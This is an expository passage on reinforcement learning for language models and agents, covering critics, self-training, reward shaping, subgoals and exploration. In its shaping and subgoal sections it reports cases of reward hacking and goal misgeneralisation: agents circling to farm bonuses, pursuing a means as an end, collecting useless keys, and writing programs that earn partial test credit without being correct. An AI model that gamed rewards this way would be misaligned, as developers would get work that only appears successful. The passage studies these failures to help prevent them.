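$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the change from one estimate to the next. At $\lambda = 1$ with no discount, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the prediction, so there is no bootstrapping.

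The coding agent's estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.6 when it reproduced the bug. If it then fails, reproducing the bug gets an advantage of +0.3 at $\lambda = 0$ but −0.3 at $\lambda = 1$, and the next step gets −0.6 in both cases. Without bootstrapping ($\lambda = 1$), no step of a failed attempt can earn a positive advantage, because the outcome is 0 and the prediction is never below 0. A developer who sets $\lambda$ to 1 to avoid errors therefore loses what made attempt 1 useful in the A, B, C example.

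A low $\lambda$ is a problem for long texts because the weight of the actual outcome shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with every token between the one being trained and the end. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the outcome has a weight of about $10^{-35}$ in the training signal for the first of 8,000 tokens, so that signal comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates. Recent methods move $\lambda$ closer to 1 as the text gets longer, which keeps the outcome's weight roughly constant.

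Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a critic used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Agents' attempts vary greatly in length, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. With a critic to supply the baseline, the developer can run one attempt per problem and train on it as soon as it ends. A model of 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 97.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 93.5 for GRPO with the same stabilising changes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, the method raised the model's score from 23.0 to 29.8 percent, against 27.0 for GRPO. Replacing the critic with a running average of each problem's recent rewards lowered the AIME score to 79.8. The researchers trained the critic only on final outcomes,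 never on its own estimates.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) first trained a critic on targets that mixed outcomes with the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic soon accounted for nearly all the variation in its targets, which is the usual measure of a good critic, but the training of the model itself stayed unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they were partly based on the critic's own predictions. Training the critic on actual rewards made the run steadier. The full method also confines the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. With one attempt per problem, it matched or beat a group-based method that made 16 attempts per problem, using the same total number of attempts.

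A critic can also use information the agent must not see, such as the correct answer, because the developer discards the critic after training. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. In Sudoku, an ordinary critic led to worse results than the group average did, while a critic that saw the completed grid led to the best results. Judging a half-filled grid without the solution requires solving most of the puzzle, which an ordinary critic cannot do well.

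*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. For agents that work in a computer terminal, PPO with a critic beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts the two tied, but GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less compute. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, but the pattern was similar in the runs on mathematics and simulated control.

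Little of the critic's benefit in those runs came from bootstrapping. The version of PPO that relied most heavily on its own estimates did worse than GRPO at large batch sizes in six of seven settings and tied in the seventh. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that removing bootstrapping from the most lightly bootstrapped version changed its scores by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic helped mainly by providing a better baseline. However, Venkatraman and colleagues found that very little bootstrapping, with $\lambda$ at 0.999888, clearly beat none on a set of reasoning puzzles. A critic may not be necessary even for learning from single attempts, since *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) does this without one.

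This is mixed support for the claim that agents must learn from their own estimates. Learned estimates save much compute when each attempt uses a lot of it, as on long tasks. But the strong form of value bootstrapping, in which a successful attempt makes a failed one valuable, plays only a small part in how developers train language models.

### Training on one's own answers

Training language models on their own reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). The model sees a few worked examples, solves many problems step by step, and then learns by expert iteration from the solutions that reach the correct answer. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes, this requires a final answer for each problem but no worked solution.

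STaR also makes use of problems that the model gets wrong. The developer gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks it to write reasoning that leads there. The model then trains on this reasoning as though it had found the answer unaided, so even a problem it never solves on its own can produce a training example. All the new information comes from the answer key and none from the failed attempt, so the method doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved.

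The method also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was too weak to bootstrap even in arithmetic. When questions are easy to guess, the developer also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 80. About 40 guesses will be right, so about two thirds of the reasoning that the developer keeps will be bad. Giving the model the answer as a hint weakens the check on its answers further, because the model can then reach the right answer by any argument.

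### Self-play and self-set tasks

STaR is limited to problems that people have written. In a game, an agent can avoid this limit by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Self-play also keeps wins from being rare. A beginner who plays a grandmaster may win less than one game in a thousand, and each result then carries at most about a hundredth of a bit of information. Two equally strong players each win about half the time if draws are rare, so each result carries nearly a full bit. This stays true as the agent improves, because its opponent improves too. The rules of the game determine who won, so the agent cannot misjudge the outcome.

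A model can set itself tasks even when it has no opponent, as in program repair. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one pretrained language model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. To propose a task, it looks at earlier examples and writes a new program and an input. A computer runs the program and discards it if it fails to run, is unsafe, or can give different outputs for the same input. Otherwise, it records the output, which gives the model a task with a known answer that no person had to write.

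Suppose the program reverses a list and removes the first item, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives the output [2, 1]. The model can practise deduction by predicting the output from the program and the input, or abduction by finding an input that produces [2, 1]. For induction, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program. In each case, the computer can check the answer by running code. The ban on varying outputs keeps training from rewarding the solver for luck, since a program that returned a random number would have no fixed answer.

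Running the code shows whether an answer is right, but not whether the task was worth setting. A model rewarded only for proposing valid tasks could write thousands of programs that add 1 to a number. A developer can discourage this by giving the proposer a reward of $1-p$ for a task that the solver passes at rate $p$, and nothing if the solver always or never passes. This favours tasks that the solver can only just manage. Difficulty is still a poor guide to usefulness, since a task such as long multiplication by hand can be difficult without being useful. The model in *LegoEnv* hardly improved on separate tests even though developers had supplied its environments, and a model that chooses its own tasks could end up training on even less useful ones.

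### What the check has to do

A model that trains on its own answers learns only from the selection, so everything depends on the check. Say the model is right with probability $p$, and the check accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Among the accepted answers, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Selection improves the data if $t$ is larger than $f$, does nothing if they are equal, and makes the data worse if $t$ is smaller. When the check runs a deterministic program, $f$ is nearly 0. With a yes-or-no answer key, $f$ is one half for a guesser.

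By the formula, selection can improve the training data even when the checker is less reliable than the model that writes the answers. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and an independent checker correctly judges 80 percent of both right and wrong answers, 97 percent of the accepted answers are right. The common rule that the checker must be more reliable than the model is still a sensible precaution when a model marks its own work, because the errors are then far from independent. Qwen3-4B, checking its own answers to olympiad problems, caught only 12.5 percent of the wrong ones, so $f$ was 0.875. Even if it accepted every right answer, selection would multiply the odds of a right answer by only 1.14. At that rate, a model that was right half the time would train on answers that were 53 percent right.

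Self-training also stalls eventually when the check is sound. The model learns nothing more from problems it always solves and gets no examples from those it never solves. Ding's model likewise gained little from further rounds of relabelling its own failures.

The worst case is a firm misconception, which leads the model to rate wrong answers above right ones. Suppose the model is right on 30 percent of such questions, and accepts half of its right answers but 90 percent of its wrong ones. Then 19 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns to match them and repeats the process, only 12 percent of the next accepted set are right. Meanwhile, the share of its answers that the model accepts rises from 78 to 82 percent. A developer who watched only that figure would think the model was improving, much as the critic in the experiment by Qi and colleagues seemed to be predicting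 well when it was mostly predicting its own estimates.

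## Subgoals and easier tasks

Value estimates and self-generated data both need some successes to start from. A developer can help the agent reach its first success sooner by changing what it has to do. One way is to score subgoals, which are intermediate results the agent can reach before the final goal. Another is to add easier tasks to the training set.

### Cutting a task into parts

Take the 20-step task again, with an agent that gets each step right 70 percent of the time and completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. Suppose the developer cuts it into four parts of five steps, scores each part separately, and lets the agent start from the beginning of any part. The agent then gets through a part with probability

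$$0.7^5 \approx 0.168$$

or about once in six attempts. It needs about 24 of these short attempts to succeed once at every part, and they contain only as many steps as six full attempts. For a task of $n$ steps in $k$ equal parts, with a chance $q$ of getting each step right, the expected number of steps falls from $n/q^{n}$ to $n/q^{n/k}$. The saving is large because cutting the task divides the exponent.

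When the agent trains on one part at a time, 95 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success and so change the parameters, compared with 1.3 percent for the whole task. If training raises the success rate on each of the four parts to 90 percent, the agent will complete the whole task $0.9^4$, or 66 percent, of the time.

Without restarts, the agent would reach the second part once in six attempts, the third once in 35 and the fourth once in 210. It could still learn, because practice on the first part would bring it to the second more often, but it would have to learn the parts in order. Restarts let it practise all four at once, but someone has to supply correct intermediate states to start from, such as a half-repaired program.

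In mathematics, written solutions can be used to make hard problems easier. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They gave the model the opening of a correct solution and asked it to finish. Where possible, they used the shortest opening from which the model had succeeded at least once. Half of the training problems came with such an opening, and the model trained only on its own continuations. On competition problems it had not trained on, its single-try score rose from 48 percent to as much as 58 percent.

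Practice from the middle of a solution can help a model that has to start from the beginning. Qu and colleagues think this is because reasoning models backtrack. A model given the opening of a solution often goes back over it, and so passes through states it could have reached by itself. To test this, they told the model not to restate or revisit the opening. It then did better on problems that came with an opening and worse on problems that didn't.

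### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Scoring a subgoal usually means adding a bonus to the reward, a practice called reward shaping. A careless bonus can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never does. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the number of parts the agent has finished. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, add

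$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. The theorem is that any policy that is best with these bonuses is also best without them, and the reverse.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

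If the potential is zero after the attempt ends, this equals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of bonus can give a worse policy the highest total reward.

In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) reduce the problem to a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards it adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a total of $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus is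 instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back also loses 3, so the two moves total $-2$, as they would without bonuses.

Since the bonuses add up to a constant, their benefit comes from timing, because the agent learns sooner whether a move was good. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its value estimates. This helps an algorithm that learns values step by step. But plain GRPO uses only the total for each attempt, and every attempt at a task starts from the same situation, so the bonuses would add the same amount to every total and subtracting the group's average would remove them. To get GRPO past the zero-reward barrier, an agent has to keep some credit when its attempt fails, which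 the theorem does not cover.

### Four methods that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more detailed rewards can get a model past that barrier. Their task uses a star graph, in which several branches spread out from a central node. The model is given a list of the graph's connections, along with the central node and the tip of one branch, and must write out the path between those two nodes. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers can set its difficulty exactly. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved the hard version, which had ten branches of length ten.

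They tried four methods, three of which go beyond plain outcome rewards.

| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | A variant of GRPO that uses only the outcome | No attempt succeeded |
| VinePPO | Runs extra continuations before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in their success rate | No continuation succeeded |
| Progress Rewards | Does the same with continuations by another model, the "prover" | No continuation succeeded; with stronger provers, the trained model's text broke down |
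| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right | Very large penalties on failures broke down the model's text, and milder settings taught it nothing |

All four methods finished with a success rate of zero because they couldn't produce a first success to build on. Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-by-step methods about five times as long as the others, in case they were merely slow. All four did solve a small version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 percent.

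The stronger provers solved about 65 percent of the hard graphs in one case and 85 percent in the other. They gave non-zero credit to about half of the steps or more, but the model still learned nothing useful. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model. A step that helps a prover may not help a model that can't continue from it.

Changing the data did work. When the researchers mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of medium ones, which had five branches of length five, and trained with Dr. GRPO and outcome rewards alone, the model learned to solve the hard graphs. The 65 percent prover had trained only on medium graphs, so much of the skill carries over before the model has earned any reward on a hard graph.

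Two easier mixtures of graphs failed to teach the model to solve the hard ones. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which doesn't work with ten branches. When the easy graphs had five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half.

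A developer can't always tell in advance which tasks teach the right procedure. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this may not matter, since mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts also worked. But they tested only one puzzle and one model, and say it is an open question whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

### Partial credit that survives failure

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) overcame the barrier in a programming experiment by changing the reward. They used Manufactoria, the colour-pattern language on which SDPO had struggled. Their 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at every problem, and it learned nothing from ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward.

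Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than 1 percent of programs passing every test. They switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed under 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. With 768 attempts per step, the model made roughly 350,000 attempts during those 450 steps. They call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after long stagnation. A developer who judged the run by its success rate would probably have stopped it before the jump.

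Partial credit worked here, whereas VinePPO's step rewards did nothing on the star graph. The difference lies in where the numbers come from. VinePPO values a point in an attempt by how often the model succeeds from there. If $\hat V$ is that success rate, a step earns

$$\hat V(\text{after the step}) - \hat V(\text{before the step})$$

When no continuation succeeds, this is $0 - 0$ at every step. The method distributes the final outcome over the steps, so it provides no signal until some attempt succeeds. A test, by contrast, measures the program directly. If four failing programs pass 2, 3, 3 and 4 of ten tests, their rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and GRPO can favour the last over the first. None of the four methods on the star graph used such a measurement, such as credit for each correct node in the path.

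Improving on a useful measurement must also bring the model closer to the goal. On a harder Manufactoria family, called PREPEND, credit per test rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Part of the credit may have been too easy to earn, since a program that rejects every string passes all the tests in which rejection is correct, without checking for the pattern. This is also a reason to switch back to the strict reward, because a model that keeps earning partial credit can get stuck writing programs that pass most tests but are never fully correct.

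### Which easier tasks help

Two tasks of similar difficulty may not prepare a model equally well for a third. Sun and colleagues also tried to replace partial credit with a series of easier problem families. Training on programs that match repeated patterns, a task similar to the target, led to near-complete mastery of the target family. Training on programs that treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers did not. This family was about as hard as the pattern-matching one, but it doesn't resemble the target task.

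Unrelated easy tasks can even do harm. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard mathematics problems with 256 that the model solved about 30 percent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below where it did when trained on the hard problems alone. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one considerably slowed learning on the hard problem. Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of those that don't yet.

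This limits the advice to mix in everything available. One procedure solves star graphs of every size, so practice on medium graphs also helps with hard ones, but two mathematics problems may have very little in common. Mixing probably works when the training set contains a chain of tasks that build on one another, and a developer with an unfamiliar task may not have such a chain.

### Step rewards learned from data

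Where some attempts do succeed, a developer can learn step rewards from them. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell whether a situation and action came from a successful attempt or a failed one. If it gives probability $\hat f$ to success, the step's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{\hat f}{1-\hat f}\right)$$

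where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and the clip keeps it within fixed limits. A step with $\hat f = 0.8$ gets a bonus of about $+1.39\lambda$, one with $\hat f = 0.2$ gets $-1.39\lambda$, and one that is equally typical of both gets nothing. The classifier keeps training as new attempts come in.

This bonus is not a difference of potentials, but the researchers proved that the policy that maximises it also maximises the outcome reward if the environment is deterministic and exact counts replace the classifier. The proof uses the fact that an agent that has succeeded from a given step in such an environment can do so again.

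The method roughly halved the steps needed to bring $\pi_0$, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot-control model, to 90 percent success on four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, it raised the success rate above 80 percent on all three tasks, including two on which outcome rewards alone had produced no improvement. Failed attempts contributed to these gains. In a separate simulated test, the agent learned more slowly as Tsao and colleagues replaced more of the classifier's failed examples with successful ones.

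But a classifier needs examples of success. The robots began with policies that already worked sometimes, and when the researchers trained an agent from scratch, they gave it 200 successful demonstrations. Without any successes, the method would fail, as VinePPO would.

### Step rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function before any attempt at a task has succeeded, because it can draw on facts from its training, such as that a key opens a door. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds and trained simple agents on them. They found two common kinds of error and one rarer kind.

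The worst problem was reward flooding. In a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps in any direction earned a full point, so the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. The bicycle experiment had the same flaw 28 years earlier. Other functions had errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Occasionally the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

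The researchers then ran short tests of each function, reported the symptoms to the language model and let it revise the code up to three times. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No bonus | First draft | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor (key behind a corridor) | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
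| LavaGap (avoid lava) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms (cross several rooms) | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On the first two tasks, even a flawed bonus was better than none. On the other two, where the agent often succeeded without help, every kind of bonus lowered the average. The table also overstates the benefit of revision, because the revisions were written using a list of common mistakes that was not provided for the first drafts. When the researchers provided the same list and a full description of the environment for the first drafts, the misreadings disappeared, and revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons.

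For agents that work on real websites, a language model can write subgoals in ordinary words. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, found that getting stuck midway caused 42 to 49 percent of failures. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro list milestones for each task and trained a network to estimate progress through them. The agent received a bonus whenever the estimate rose. A 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, rose from 6.4 to 43.0 percent. The best earlier open model reached 38.8 percent.

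The milestones predicted success well but imperfectly. Of the attempts that completed every milestone, 79 percent succeeded at the task, and 40 percent of successful attempts had missed at least one milestone. The bonus resembles a difference of potentials, but the researchers left out the discount and trained the value estimates separately, so they point out that the 1999 theorem does not apply. Larger bonuses did lower the success rate.

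### Subgoals as means and as ends

An agent can also set its own subgoals, as a coding agent does when it decides to reproduce a bug before fixing it. In the options framework, which *MIRA* (2026) traces to Sutton and others in 1999, pursuing a subgoal involves situations where it makes sense to start, a way of acting, and a condition for stopping. If the agent judges its own progress, training will also reinforce its misjudgements.

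In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models look back over an attempt and mark each of their own actions as useful or not. In one example, the model marked inventory checks as useful 81 percent of the time. After the agent was trained on such marks, inventory checks made up 24 percent of its actions. Training on the marks still raised the average success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model across three environments from 28.2 to 32.8 percent. Adding a reward for marks that agreed with the environment's score raised it to 36.5 percent.

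An agent values a subgoal as a means if it pursues the subgoal only while that helps with the final goal. If it keeps pursuing the subgoal when that no longer helps, training has made the subgoal an end. For example, looking at the inventory helps an agent before it cooks a meal, but looking for the tenth time in a row does not.

The form of the bonus affects which of these happens. Under the rule of Ng and colleagues, an agent that stays at a subgoal earns $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s)$ per step, which is never above zero for a positive potential. With a flat bonus, the agent earns a reward for every step it stays. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to show how much harm a small flat bonus can do. The agent waits in a common state, passes through a means state with reward $-1$, reaches a goal state with reward $M$, and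 returns to the common state.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and the agent spends an average of 100 steps waiting in each round. Going round earns $99/102$, or about 0.97 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for being at the means, a twentieth of the value of the goal, going round appears to earn $105/102$, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 5. An agent that maximises this reward stays at the means forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The example depends on the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely but stay at the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues name reward shaping as one common source of such mistakes.

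An agent can learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake even if the subgoal is never rewarded. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a maze earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

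The outcome reward could not have prevented this, because in the training mazes an agent pursuing keys behaved almost exactly like one pursuing chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same point about a version of this environment, where the two goals can barely be told apart in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests but can be in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. A developer can find out which goal an agent has learned by testing it where the subgoal is no longer useful. This is straightforward if the developer chose the subgoal, but if the agent chose it, the developer may not know there is anything to test.

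## Exploration

Subgoals and easier tasks work because someone has already specified part of the path to success. Without that guidance, the agent must find its first success by itself, and if its usual behaviour never succeeds, it has to act differently. Exploration is acting to gain experience that the agent's usual behaviour would not produce.

An agent explores by keeping some record of where it has been and using it to decide where to go next. Developers often approximate this with randomness, for instance by raising a language model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. But an agent that acts randomly ignores what it has already seen, so it may cross the same room many times before it tries the door.

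### The combination lock

A shorter version of the combination lock from the Q-learning experiment might have 20 positions and two buttons. A wrong press ends the attempt, and only opening the lock earns a reward. An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, so it needs about a million attempts on average.

An agent that remembers what each button did can repeat the longest sequence that has worked so far, then press a button it hasn't tried at the next position. If that fails, the other button must be right, so the agent fails at most once per position. It opens the 20-position lock within 21 attempts, and after 11 on average. With 40 positions the limit rises only to 41, while the random agent needs about a trillion attempts. The exploring agent's attempts grow in proportion to the length of the lock, and its button presses grow roughly with the square of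 the length, so both grow polynomially rather than exponentially. The agent learns nearly all of the correct sequence while every reward is still 0.

The lock is an easy case because it has only about 20 situations and the agent can recognise each one. In Swamy's tree of left-or-right decisions, every sequence of choices ends somewhere different, so all endpoints are equally new. With 20 choices and one good endpoint, an agent that never repeats itself still has to check about half a million endpoints on average. Seeking novelty helps when many routes lead to a small number of recognisable situations.

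### Rewarding novelty

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to pay it for visiting unfamiliar situations. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$, a typical bonus is

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets its size. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Because the bonus fades, the real reward eventually dominates, which a flat bonus for reaching a subgoal does not allow.

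The standard test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key to score any points. DeepMind's DQN, which in 2015 learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, scored zero on it. Counting how often the agent has seen each screen image doesn't help much, since images rarely repeat exactly. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind instead estimated counts from a model of how probable each image was, given the earlier ones, and gave the agent a bonus for reaching images with low counts. After 50 million frames, their agent had reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for an agent trained without the bonus.

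Another kind of bonus is based on prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and gets a larger bonus where the model does badly. The bonus soon fades in familiar places. It should also fade for pure noise, but it doesn't. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it kept getting the bonus for changing it, and it took far longer to learn to reach the maze's goal.

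Burda and colleagues then had the agent instead predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the current screen as input, so the target is always the same for a given screen. With this bonus, an agent averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than an average human player scores.

In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs identified a different weakness. An agent uses up the bonuses near its starting point, forgets how to return to the edge of the area it has explored, and often dies on the way because it is still acting randomly. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, each stored as a tiny, blurred version of the screen. It picks a promising place, returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game, and only then tries random actions. The team then trained a network to reproduce the best routes even when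 the game varied slightly. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers also gave it information such as the room number.

Go-Explore took random actions at the edge of what it had explored. It succeeded because it saved the states it had reached and could return to them. A developer can restore a game or a copy of a program to an earlier state, but not a live website or a conversation with a customer. A later version of Go-Explore trained the agent to return to those states by itself.

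### What pretraining supplies instead

Developers of language models mostly do without exploration methods and rely on the breadth of what the model learned in pretraining. The model's first attempts at a new problem are usually sensible, so reinforcement learning only has to select the ones that work. When a model lacks something that a task requires, developers usually add it through mid-training (further text prediction on material closer to the target tasks) rather than leave the model to discover it.

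Pretraining can also limit what a model explores. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that there are far too many possible texts for a model to find rewards from scratch. Pretraining steers the model towards reasonable answers, but most texts that depart from that guidance are nonsense, and training penalises them. The model therefore stays close to what it would have written before training. Because training can reinforce only what a model tries, it cannot reinforce an approach that the model leaves out by habit or declines to try.

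### The dispute over new solutions

Yue and colleagues tested whether outcome-reward training ever finds solutions that the original model lacked. They gave the original and trained models many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. If training had taught new solutions, the trained model should have kept solving more problems than the original, no matter how many tries each model had.

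The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, as the percentage of problems solved in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

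As training went on, the model solved more problems on the first try and fewer within 256 tries. Given many tries at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the original model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Programming and visual problems followed the same pattern, and replacing GRPO with any of five other algorithms made little difference. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the score at every number of tries.

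Coverage can also rise during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also conclude that training only favours solutions the model already had, but the share of school mathematics problems their 1-billion-parameter model solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent.

The test is also a weak measure of usefulness. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per try solves it at least once in $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.01$ and $k = 256$ this is 92 percent, so a model that is right once in a hundred tries scores almost as high as one that is always right.

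Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that when the original model succeeds only after many tries, it has often reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. They had another language model check the reasoning and counted a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the model it was trained from at every number of tries up to 1,024.

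Lucky answers probably explain only part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. The original model also caught up in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, mostly early in training, but more went from solved to unsolved, so the total number solved fell. Some changes in both directions are due to chance, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 256 fails all 256 tries 37 percent of the time. A second experiment is more convincing. When the model was updated only on problems with no success in eight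 attempts, it solved more problems within 256 tries than the original did on two difficult benchmarks. Updating it only on problems it frequently solved reduced the total.

### New procedures from familiar steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of 2026, because the researchers knew all of the model's training data. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing a symbol with a string, and the reverse. They pretrained a small model on chains of single replacements, then trained it with reinforcement learning to reduce long strings to one symbol. The reward depended on the final symbol and the format of the steps.

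On the harder problems, working one step at a time took more text than the model could write, so it could succeed only by taking shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" when the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 tries at each. After GRPO, the model solved problems from these groups within 16 tries. Valid shortcuts were rare at first, became common after about 5,000 rounds of training, and were more common than single steps by about 12,500.

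Success-only training improved faster than GRPO at first but then stalled, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that appeared in successful attempts. GRPO suppressed these shortcuts because they were more common in failed attempts. The success-only model also tried plenty of shortcuts, so GRPO's advantage came from selecting better among them.

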